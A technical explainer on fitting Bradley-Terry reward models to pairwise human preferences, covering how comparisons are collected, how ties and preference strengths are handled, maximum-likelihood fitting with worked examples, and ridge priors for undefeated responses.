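# Fitting reward models to randomly sampled pairwise preferences and measuring how well they predict

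## What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. The higher the score, the more people should prefer the response. Developers build reward models from comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They collect many comparisons from many people, then fit the model so that its scores best account for the choices. The statistical methods are much older than language models and come from psychology, food tasting and chess.

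Reward models have two main uses. A developer can sample several responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the top one. The scores can also supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model writes responses and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, likens the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, such as a video game that awards points, except that developers have to learn the rewards from people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered it too expensive for people to supply every reward directly, since reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what their system did.

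### Comparing instead of grading

Grading each item from 1 to 5 would show the size of a difference directly, but people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators judged aesthetic quality, the average grade ranged from 2.30 for the harshest annotator to 3.65 for the most generous, and the share of extreme grades (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Two such annotators may still agree entirely about which item is better. A comparison removes the effect of harshness because it applies equally to both items. Agreement was only modestly higher with comparisons. The rank correlation between one annotator and the group consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 for comparisons and from 0.714 to 0.870 for grades.

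Studies of other material mostly had similar results. Eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) worked faster and agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them. To make the two methods comparable, the researchers turned each person's ratings into implied comparisons and dropped the pairs the person had rated equal. Dropping those pairs should favor ratings by removing many close calls, which strengthens the result, but eight people is a small sample. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that annotators who saw translations side by side agreed more about the two best systems in both language pairs. For other systems, the results depended on the language pair.

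Christiano and colleagues likewise chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. In their experiment, they replaced the person with a program that had access to the true reward, and fitted the reward model either to the program's comparisons or to the true reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much there. On Atari games, neither method did consistently better. Because the program labels consistently in both cases, this result concerns ease of fitting and is not evidence about human consistency.

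Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone now trains on pairwise choices. Annotators may mark how strongly they prefer a response, but developers usually keep only the choice.

A single judgment that A is better than B doesn't show whether A is slightly or vastly better. The size of the difference shows up only in how often people disagree, since a fair number will pick B if A is only slightly better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Because people disagree, a model of their judgments has to predict the probability that they will prefer A to B.

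### From a score gap to a probability

The Bradley-Terry model supplies them. Of the derivations in Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, perhaps the easiest starts from odds. Suppose people prefer A to B with odds of 2 to 1, and B to C with odds of 3 to 1. A simple consistent rule for A against C is to multiply, which gives 6 to 1. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-odds of A over C equal the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Quantities that add up along a chain in this way behave like distances along a line. Each response can therefore have a position on the line, its score s, such that

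log(P / (1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B)

where P is the probability that A beats B. Solving for P gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The probability that A beats B can also be written as exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))). Each response has a positive strength, exp(s), and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths.

The unit of these scores is the logit. A few gaps are worth keeping in mind:

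| Score gap (logits) | Odds for the better response | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

As the score gap widens, each additional logit raises the predicted win rate by less. The first adds 23 percentage points and the third only 7. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve with a different unit (about 174 Elo points to the logit). The predicted win rate approaches 100% as the gap widens, but human judges sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the win rate at a gap of 3 logits from 95% to about 91%.

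### Only differences count

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the gap between A and B, since (s(A) + 5) − (s(B) + 5) = s(A) − s(B), so every probability stays the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies, however many are collected. Analysts set it by convention, usually by making the scores average zero.

If people only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ between prompts. A reward model may give 4 to a recipe and 1 to a poem written for a different prompt, but the comparisons provide no evidence that the recipe is better.

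Stretching the scores, however, changes the predicted win rates. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 logit into 2 and raises the predicted win rate from 73% to 88%, and observed win rates can show which prediction is right. Stretching doesn't affect which of several candidates scores highest, because it preserves their order. A reward model can therefore rank responses well and still predict win rates badly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that improving a language model's outputs requires only the right order, so the Bradley-Terry formula is one option among several.

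### From handwriting samples to language models

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed that a judge comparing two items, such as handwriting samples, picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The impression each item makes varies from one occasion to the next and is normally distributed around the item's scale value, s. If the impressions vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, then P(A beats B) = Φ((s(A) − s(B)) / (σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

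Replacing the normal distribution with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve from the statistics of extreme values, gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The choice hardly matters in practice, since both Hamilton and colleagues and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, report that the fitted models are usually very similar.

Thurstone first considered variation within a single judge who wavers. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from judges who never waver. Each has a fixed personal bias, and chance only determines who receives the pair. Then a 73% win rate for A means that 73% of people prefer A. Thurstone thought that, for practical purposes, the model could safely be extended from one judge to a group if the group was "not split in some curious way".

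The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had developed the Bradley-Terry formula for chess tournaments by the late 1920s. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Bradley came to it through his work on taste tests, where tasters tire less if they try only a few samples at a time. In one of their examples, two tasters each compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with one taster and 7 of 10 with the other. Pooling their scores would have hidden this disagreement, which is the kind Thurstone had set aside.

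Christiano and colleagues applied the formula to deep reinforcement learning. Their judges compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. After about 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were mixed with 5,500 comparisons. Developers of language models later adopted the method, using written responses instead of clips.

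### Two tasks and two answers to "how many comparisons?"

Bradley and Terry used their formula to estimate a score for each of three diets. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula to fit a function that could score clips nobody had watched. These two tasks need very different amounts of data.

The pork example uses per-response scores, where each response in a fixed set has its own free parameter. The fit uses only the record of which response won each comparison, not the text of the responses, so a new response has no score until people have compared it with another.

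A neural reward model computes the score from the text. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It scores every response with the same parameters, so training on a comparison between two responses also changes the scores of similar responses, and it can score a response that nobody has judged.

Sun and colleagues compare the amount of data in Chatbot Arena with that in typical RLHF datasets. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of rival language models, had collected over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, which is ample for estimating one score per model. In RLHF data, each response usually appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that the theoretical minimum for estimating N scores under random pairing is of order N log N comparisons.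 With only N/2, a separate score for each response can't be estimated reliably, because each response has one win or one loss and no comparison links one pair to another. A network can still learn from such sparse data because it uses the words of the responses, which relate the pairs to each other. If answers that address the question consistently beat answers that evade it over thousands of prompts, the network can learn that pattern without seeing any response twice.

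When each response has its own score, the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of responses, so the natural measure is comparisons per response, k. How well a neural reward model learns depends on the total number of comparisons, the variety of the prompts and the difficulty of the pattern, while the number of responses matters little in itself. Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for such networks that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, at a rate that depends on how smooth the true reward is and how many dimensions the numerical representation of the text has. The bound does not depend on the number of responses to each prompt. With thousands of dimensions, however, the guaranteed rate is too slow to help in planning a data set unless the true reward is extraordinarily smooth.

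### The running case: 100 responses and 500 comparisons

Suppose a language model has written 100 responses to one prompt, and their true scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit. People make 500 comparisons, each between two responses drawn at random, so each response appears in k = 500 × 2 / 100 = 10 comparisons on average. About nine in ten of the 4,950 possible pairs are never compared.

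With a spread of 1 logit, the judgments are fairly hard. The median gap between two random responses is about 0.95 logits, and at that gap the better one wins 72% of the time. The best of the 100 is typically about 2.5 logits above the average and would beat an average response 92% of the time. Two people who judged the same random pair would agree about 64% of the time, compared with 71.4% among the experts on research reports, so this case is somewhat noisier than that data set.

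These 500 comparisons would be poor training data for a neural reward model because they all concern one prompt. They are a reasonable start for estimating per-response scores, but ten comparisons per response still leave a lot of noise. The expected number of wins out of 10 is 5 for an average response and about 6 for one that is half a logit better, and each count has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Ranking the two by their wins would put them in the wrong order about one time in four.

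## Drawing random pairs and collecting the judgments

The 500 comparisons in the running case could come from several procedures. In all of them, someone chooses prompts, samples responses, draws pairs, decides which response the annotator sees first, writes instructions and records the answers. Some mistakes at these steps are easy to correct afterwards, but no analysis can correct the others.

### From prompts to recorded answers

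The prompts should resemble those the reward model will later score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected data for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out a previous version. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took at most 200 from any one user. They also never split one user's prompts between the training and test data. Otherwise, near-copies of training prompts in the test data could have made the reward model look better than it was.

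A language model picks its words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely next word, so repeated samples are nearly identical. Higher temperatures make the responses more varied. Temperature and the choice of models together determine the spread of the true scores. Adding responses from a much weaker model to the 100 in the running case would widen the spread and make many comparisons easy.

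Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected comparisons between Reddit post summaries from a mix of sources. About 28,000 comparisons included the original poster's own summary, and more than 17,000 were between two samples from the same model. The researchers had no systematic plan for the mix and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

After drawing a pair, the collector should flip a coin to decide which response comes first. People may still favor one position, but each response is then equally likely to benefit.

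The instructions define what "better" means. Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators six criteria in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary represents the post well and ending with its style. Annotators also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they read the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they already knew the story. For InstructGPT, annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the reward model learned a somewhat different sense of "better" from the one used in those evaluations. According to Lambert, labs don't normally release instructions like these.

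A useful record of a comparison contains the prompt, both responses, the models that generated them, the order in which the responses appeared on the screen, the annotator's identity and the answer on its original scale. An analyst can later reduce "much better" to a simple choice, but can't recover the strength of the preference if only the choice was recorded.

### Three kinds of random pairs

The simplest design for a fixed set of responses is to draw each comparison uniformly at random from the 4,950 possible pairs, independently of earlier draws. Each of the 100 responses then appears 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. About three responses would appear four times or fewer, and about five would appear 16 times or more. Around 24 of the 500 comparisons would repeat an earlier pair. Uneven coverage matters more with fewer comparisons. With only 100, about 13 responses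 would never appear.

A balanced draw removes this variation. The collector shuffles the 100 responses and pairs off neighbors in the shuffled list, which gives 50 comparisons with each response in exactly one. Ten shuffles give 500 comparisons, with each response in exactly 10. If a pair comes up again, the collector can reshuffle. If the error variance of a score is inversely proportional to the number of times people judged the response, which is roughly right, balancing lowers the average error variance by about 11% without requiring more comparisons, so it is the better default for a fixed set. Independent draws are slightly more practical in one respect, because collection can stop at any point, whereas stopping in the middle of a balanced round leaves some responses one comparison short.

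Most data for neural reward models comes from a third design, in which the collector samples two fresh responses to each prompt and has them compared once. Five hundred comparisons then cover 500 prompts and 1,000 responses.

| Design, with 500 comparisons | Prompts | Responses | Comparisons per response | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform pairs | 1 | 100 | 10 on average, usually 4 to 16 | Per-response scores |
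| Balanced draw | 1 | 100 | Exactly 10 | Per-response scores |
| Two fresh responses per prompt | 500 | 1,000 | Exactly 1 | Training a neural reward model |

On its own, the phrase "500 random comparisons" could describe any of these designs. None of them uses earlier answers to choose the next pair.

### Ranking several responses at once

Reading takes much of an annotator's time, and one way to use that time well is to collect more than one comparison from each reading. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses implies an answer for each of K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for 4 responses and 36 for 9. The 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

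The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses provide less information than 36 separate comparisons, because some pairs follow from others. If an annotator places A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. Nine responses have only 9! = 362,880 possible orders, while separate answers to 36 yes-or-no questions have 2^36, or about 69 billion, possible combinations. The ranking can therefore carry at most about 18 bits of information, compared with 36 bits for the separate answers.

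Errors in the pairs are also correlated. If the annotator overlooks a false claim in one response and ranks that response first, the oversight affects eight pairs. Eight people who each judged one of those pairs would probably not all miss the claim.

Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem in training. When they shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. Each response could appear in as many as eight separate updates. They then processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged the penalty over them, so that a ranking of nine responses counted no more than a ranking of four. This stopped the overfitting and much improved accuracy on validation data. It also took less computation, because the network processed each response only once.

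In the running case, 50 rankings of five responses would also yield 500 pairs and an average of 10 comparisons per response. Annotators would read 250 responses instead of 1,000. However, each response's 10 comparisons would come from only two or three readings, so its score would be less precise than one based on 10 separate comparisons. Ranking may still yield more information per hour of annotation. Treating the 500 pairs as independent would make the error bars too narrow. An analyst who holds out some comparisons for testing also has to keep all pairs from one ranking on the same side of the split.

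### Choices, ties and strengths

The simplest answer format is a forced choice between the two responses. Other formats allow a tie or ask how strong the preference is. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale in the style of Chatbot Arena, which has a tie in the middle, with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for its early Claude models. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favor one response.

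When two responses are equally good, a forced choice between them is random. This adds noise but doesn't bias the scores, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% win rate when two scores are equal. Counting a tie as half a win for each response gives the same average without the noise.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend this idea to finer answers. They turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, for example 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and choose the scores that minimize the total of

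−Z log P − (1 − Z) log(1 − P)

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins. If Z is always 0 or 1, this is the usual penalty for fitting a reward model. They prove that finer answers tighten a standard bound on how badly the fitted model can do on new data. The proof assumes that Z, averaged over annotators, equals the share of people who prefer the first response.

Their experiment simulated judgments by treating the win probabilities from a strong existing reward model as the truth. They generated judgments on coarser and finer scales and trained two small models on them. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which a reward model should score the better response higher. The smaller model's accuracy was 76.7% with forced choices, 80.2% with ties allowed and 81.0% with five levels. The larger model's was 82.4%, 85.8% and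 85.8%. Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, the differences were less than half a percentage point.

The simulated answers were constructed to satisfy the assumption about averages, so the experiment measures how much well-calibrated answers would help, and people may not give such answers. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response, but guessing what other people think is a different task from judging the responses.

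A second experiment kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear pattern, but including some ties greatly improved the predicted probabilities. The researchers measured these by log loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.69. Without ties, the two models had losses of 1.04 and 6.48, so their confident predictions were worse than that baseline. With a quarter of the examples tied, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. A tie is direct evidence that the gap between two responses is small, which the model would otherwise have to infer from disagreement. Training only on ties failed, because a model can then fit every example by giving all responses the same score.

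In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), human annotators rated one response in each pair as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for small differences. The same pairs already had separate helpfulness grades on a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal grades, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, so forced choices can reveal differences that the grades don't show. But in 22% of the tasks, annotators disagreed so evenly that their average answer rounded to zero, which is effectively a tie.

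Wang and colleagues then compared three ways of using the strength of a preference. Let g be the winner's score minus the loser's, m be the strength of the preference from 1 to 3, and σ be the Bradley-Terry formula that turns g into a probability.

| Method | Penalty for one pair | RewardBench score | RewardBench score after first training on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(g) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
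| Margin | −log σ(g − m) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | −m log σ(g) | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The margin method trains the model to leave a wider gap between the two rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled method counts a "much better" pair three times, and it raised the score by about one point in both setups. That gain is modest and comes from one base model on one benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks did not consistently improve.

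Either use of preference strength also spreads the scores too far apart. Emphatic answers usually favor the better response, so counting them three times makes that response appear to win more often than it does. The model then predicts win rates that are too extreme.

Dropping close calls has the same stretching effect. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the Llama 3 developers collected preferences at four levels of strength, then merged the top two and discarded the other two. If the scores should predict win rates, it is safer to offer a tie or a strength scale, keep all the answers and count ties as half a win.

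### One answer or several per pair

A budget of 500 answers could cover 500 pairs once or about 167 pairs three times. Repeating a pair makes its label more reliable. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common of three answers, agreement with their own judgments rose from 72% to 77%. They still collected only one answer for most pairs, to get as many labels as possible.

Judging new pairs rather than repeating old ones was probably right for estimating scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a repeat judgment on a pair is about as informative as a judgment on a new pair with a similar gap, but the new pair also links the responses to more opponents. With only 167 random pairs in the running example, about three of the 100 responses would never appear.

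Majority voting also discards information, because a 3-0 vote and a 2-1 vote produce the same label. It exaggerates the gaps between scores too. At a true gap of 1 logit, a single person picks the better response 73% of the time, while a majority of three picks it 82% of the time. A model fitted to the majority labels would put the gap at about 1.5 logits. When several people judge each pair, it is therefore better to fit the scores to their individual answers.

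Another reason to collect new pairs for neural reward models is that they bring new prompts and text. These models can also learn from fairly noisy labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the labels in four public data sets, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the data set and model. Shen and colleagues describe all four data sets as extremely robust to noise, but the lower figure is weak support for that. Guessing is right half the time, and a model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 79% of it would be right only 55% of the time.

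Stiennon and colleagues found better evidence when they tried to clean their real data. Leaving out low-confidence answers made the reward model less accurate, so even those answers contained useful information. Leaving out the annotators who agreed least with the others didn't help.

Some questions still need answers from more than one person, though, because that is the only direct way to find out how much people disagree. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool and collected one answer for most of the rest, which looks like a sensible compromise.

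Wang and colleagues instead requested three to five answers for every pair. They averaged the three most similar answers, then removed the 10% of tasks where even those were far apart and the 22% with an average of zero. Agreement, corrected for chance, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, which they took as a sign of reliable data. Much of the rise is automatic, however, because removing disagreements raises measured agreement. The remaining pairs are also easier than the original set, so a reward model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on close calls.

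### Sizes and costs

Published collections differ so much in method that their sizes are hard to compare.

| Collection | Size | Judges | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Contractors, usually one per pair | Nine-point scale |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 training prompts | About 40 contractors | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 2022 | At least 140,000 pairs | People | Eight-point scale |
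| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2025 | 7,118 pairs after filtering | Three to five annotators for most pairs | Six-point scale, no tie |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | 26 million pairs, selected from 40 million | Mostly language models | One response chosen, one rejected |

People checked only a small fraction of the 26 million preference pairs used to train Skywork-Reward-V2. The developers gathered existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, which produced about 1 million pairs, people checked some with the help of search engines and language models, and several language models labeled others after seeing similar examples with human labels. Language models and reward models then selected and relabeled the rest without human involvement.

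Recent collections of human judgments can be far smaller, with more effort put into each pair. Examples include HelpSteer2-Preference and a 2026 collection of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Size alone is a poor guide to a data set's usefulness. In RewardBench tests by Shen and colleagues, 10,000 examples from the safety data set SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

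Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took about two minutes or more on average. At two to three minutes each, the 500 comparisons in the running case would take 17 to 25 hours. Training and checking the annotators would add to that, and Stiennon and colleagues say that quality control also took significant researcher time.

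Lambert puts a typical contract with a commercial data vendor at about $500,000 and says that buyers throw out much of the first batches while they settle on goals and methods. Vendors also favor customers with large budgets and well-known names, and their contracts often restrict the release of the data.

### Faults that show in the data

Position bias appears as a win rate other than 50% for the response shown second. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, so the second won 53% of the tasks with a winner. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If the order of each pair had been randomized, the strength of the models could not explain a difference this large. The imbalance was greatest among slight preferences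 (18.5% for the second response against 14.8% for the first), as one would expect if position matters most when the responses are close in quality.

A bias of this size is hard to detect in a small collection. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of the second-place win rate is about 2 percentage points, and it takes roughly 900 comparisons for 53.3% to be two standard errors above 50%. Language models used as judges can have much larger biases, and Wang and colleagues cite figures between 25% and 75% for early ones. The Skywork developers randomized the response order for their language-model judges.

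Analysts can find near-duplicate responses by measuring how similar the two texts in each pair are. Shen and colleagues did this by converting responses to numerical vectors. They found many more similar pairs in HH-RLHF, where both responses came from the same family of models, than in UltraFeedback, whose labels were machine-generated. Training only on dissimilar pairs often helped their smallest reward model but made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more.

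Similarly worded texts can still differ in quality. When Stiennon and colleagues had people make minimal edits to improve summaries, other people preferred the edited version 84% of the time. Deleting every similar pair would discard informative comparisons along with the useless ones. A pair is more likely to be useless if its texts are similar and repeated judgments of it also split evenly.

An analyst can tell whether one annotator dominates by counting each person's answers. Whether this matters depends on how much that person's taste differs from everyone else's. To check, the analyst can refit the scores without that person's answers and see whether the order changes, or train on some annotators and test on others. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and tested reward models on the group left out of training. The models predicted the choices of people in the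 training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%, so most of what they had learned also applied to the other annotators. All the annotators had passed the same screening test, which included agreement with the researchers' own rankings, so the gap could well be wider for the general public.

The same problem can arise with prompts. In the InstructGPT data, each customer supplied about 5 prompts on average to the reward model's training set but 28 to its validation set. The 14,399 customer prompts in the validation set therefore came from only about 500 customers, so a few heavy users with unusual requests could noticeably shift the measured accuracy.

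## Fitting one score to each response

The simplest way to score the 100 responses is to calculate the share of comparisons each one won, but that share depends on which opponents it was compared with. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, found that when each item was compared with only some of the others, the error of the win share never fell to zero, even with unlimited judgments of each pair. A Bradley-Terry fit corrects for differences in opponents. It is usually done by maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

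### The likelihood and its gradient

Any set of scores assigns a probability to every recorded answer. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of these probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

ℓ(s) = Σ w(i, j) log P(i, j)

Here w(i, j) is the number of times response i beat response j, P(i, j) is the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j, and the sum covers every ordered pair. A tie adds half a win to both w(i, j) and w(j, i).

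The gradient shows how ℓ changes when one score moves. For response i it is

∂ℓ/∂s(i) = W(i) − Σ n(i, j) P(i, j)

where W(i) is the total number of wins for response i, n(i, j) is the number of times people compared it with response j, and the sum runs over its opponents. The first term is the response's actual wins and the second is the wins that the current scores predict. If a response won 7 comparisons and the scores predict 5.5, raising its score improves the fit. At the best fit the gradient is zero, so each response's expected wins equal its actual wins.

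The fitted scores therefore depend only on which responses were compared with each other and on each response's total wins. Beating a strong opponent and losing to a weak one has the same effect as the reverse. The strength of the opponents still matters, because a response with an average score would be expected to win less often against strong opponents, so five wins against them lead to a higher score than five wins against weak ones.

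Finding the best scores is a convex problem. Each answer contributes a penalty of log(1 + exp(−g)), where g is the winner's score minus the loser's. This penalty curves upward everywhere as a function of g. Because g is a difference of scores, the total penalty curves upward or stays flat in every direction, so it has no false minima where an algorithm could get stuck. The total doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount, but the convention of a zero average rules out such shifts. With that convention, Hunter (2004) proves in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that there is at most one best fit if the comparison graph, which joins each pair of responses that people compared, is connected.

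### Three responses by hand

Suppose people compare three responses, A, B and C, in pairs, with ten comparisons per pair. A beats B 7 times, A beats C 9 times and B beats C 8 times. The win totals are 16 for A, 11 for B and 3 for C.

The log-odds of the observed win rates are 0.85 for A over B, 1.39 for B over C and 2.20 for A over C. For scores to match all three rates exactly, the gaps between them would have to equal these log-odds, and the first two would have to add up to the third. They add up to slightly more, so the fitted scores can only approximate the rates.

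Let p, q and r be the fitted probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Matching the expected wins to the actual wins gives two equations:

- For A, 10p + 10r = 16, so r = 1.6 − p.
- For B, 10(1 − p) + 10q = 11, so q = p + 0.1.

C's equation then holds automatically, because the total number of wins is fixed. The last requirement is that odds multiply along a chain, as they do in the Bradley-Terry model:

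p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q) = r/(1 − r)

At p = 0.700, the left side is 9.33 and the right side is 9.00, so p is slightly too high. At p = 0.698, they are 9.13 and 9.20, so p is slightly too low. The solution is p ≈ 0.6984. The log-odds of p gives a gap of 0.84 between the scores of A and B, and the log-odds of q gives a gap of 1.38 between those of B and C. Centering the scores on zero puts A at 1.02, B at 0.18 and C at −1.20.

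| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted gap (logits) | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.698 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 1.38 | 0.798 |
| A over C | 0.90 | 2.22 | 0.902 |

The log-likelihood is −14.36 at these scores, compared with −20.79 if all three responses had the same score.

The predictions are close because the three observed rates were nearly consistent. A fit can match every win total and still miss individual pairs. If A had instead beaten B and C 8 times each, and B had beaten C 9 times, the win totals would still be 16, 11 and 3, so the fitted scores would be identical. But the predictions would be noticeably further from the observed rates. For A over C, the prediction would be 0.90 and the observed rate 0.80.

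### When the best scores are infinite

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. worked out when finite best-fitting scores exist. For every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that has beaten one in the other group. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives an equivalent condition, that a chain of wins must lead from every response to every other.

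The condition can fail in two ways. If nobody compared any response in one group with any in the other, the data don't determine how far apart the groups' scores are. If people compared them but one group never lost, the likelihood keeps rising as that group's scores increase relative to the rest.

A single undefeated response is enough to cause the second problem. Suppose a response beat ten opponents that all have a score of 0. Its ten wins contribute −1.27 to the log-likelihood if its score is 2, −0.18 if its score is 4 and −0.02 if its score is 6. The contribution keeps rising toward zero but never reaches it, because the expected number of wins is below ten at any finite score. The best score is therefore infinite, and for a response that loses every time it is minus infinity. Software may still print a large finite score, but its size depends on when the program stopped.

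This would happen in almost every data set like the running case. With exactly ten comparisons per response and a spread of 1 logit, about two of the 100 responses would win all ten and about two would lose all ten. Independent random draws would produce about three of each, because some responses would have fewer than ten comparisons. Plain maximum likelihood is therefore unsuitable for the running case.

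Some analysts remove the items that prevent finite scores. Hunter dropped four of 87 racing drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) used a record of fights among monkeys that left out three of 66 animals for a similar reason. Removing such responses from language model data would often discard the best ones. Allowing ties helps a little, because a tie counts as half a win for the opponent, which is enough to keep an otherwise undefeated response's score finite.

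### Penalties and priors

A better remedy is to add a ridge penalty, which discourages extreme scores. The analyst then minimizes

−ℓ(s) + (λ/2) Σ s(i)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any comparisons, that the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Every λ above zero gives finite scores and exactly one solution, which automatically averages zero.

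At that solution, a response's actual wins minus its expected wins equal λ times its score. With λ = 1, a response with a score of 1.5 has won 1.5 more comparisons than the scores predict. In the three-response example, λ = 1 changes the scores from 1.02, 0.18 and −1.20 to 0.82, 0.14 and −0.96.

Newman prefers a different prior, which assumes that a player's chance of beating an average player is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This makes the prior on the scores a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of about 1.8 logits. It has the same effect as giving each response two fictitious comparisons with an average response, one won and one lost, so it needs no special software.

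The table shows the score of a response that won ten out of ten against opponents with scores of 0.

| Remedy | Fitted score (logits) |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 (λ = 0.25) | 2.6 |
| Two fictitious comparisons | 2.4 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 (λ = 1) | 1.6 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 0.5 (λ = 4) | 0.8 |

If a response wins all ten of its comparisons, its fitted score depends heavily on the prior, because ten wins only show that the score is probably high. The scores of responses with mixed records depend less on the prior.

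If the spread is roughly known, the natural choice is λ = 1/spread², which is 1 in the running case. If it isn't, as is usual, the analyst can fit the scores with several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. Theory is less helpful. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2017) uses a λ proportional to √(np log n / L), where n is the number of items, p is the share of pairs compared and L is the number of judgments per pair. This formula is meant to describe how the penalty should grow with the data, not to set λ for a single data set, and it leaves the constant open. Setting the constant to 1 would give a λ of about 6.8 in the running case, or a prior standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, which would shrink the scores far too much.

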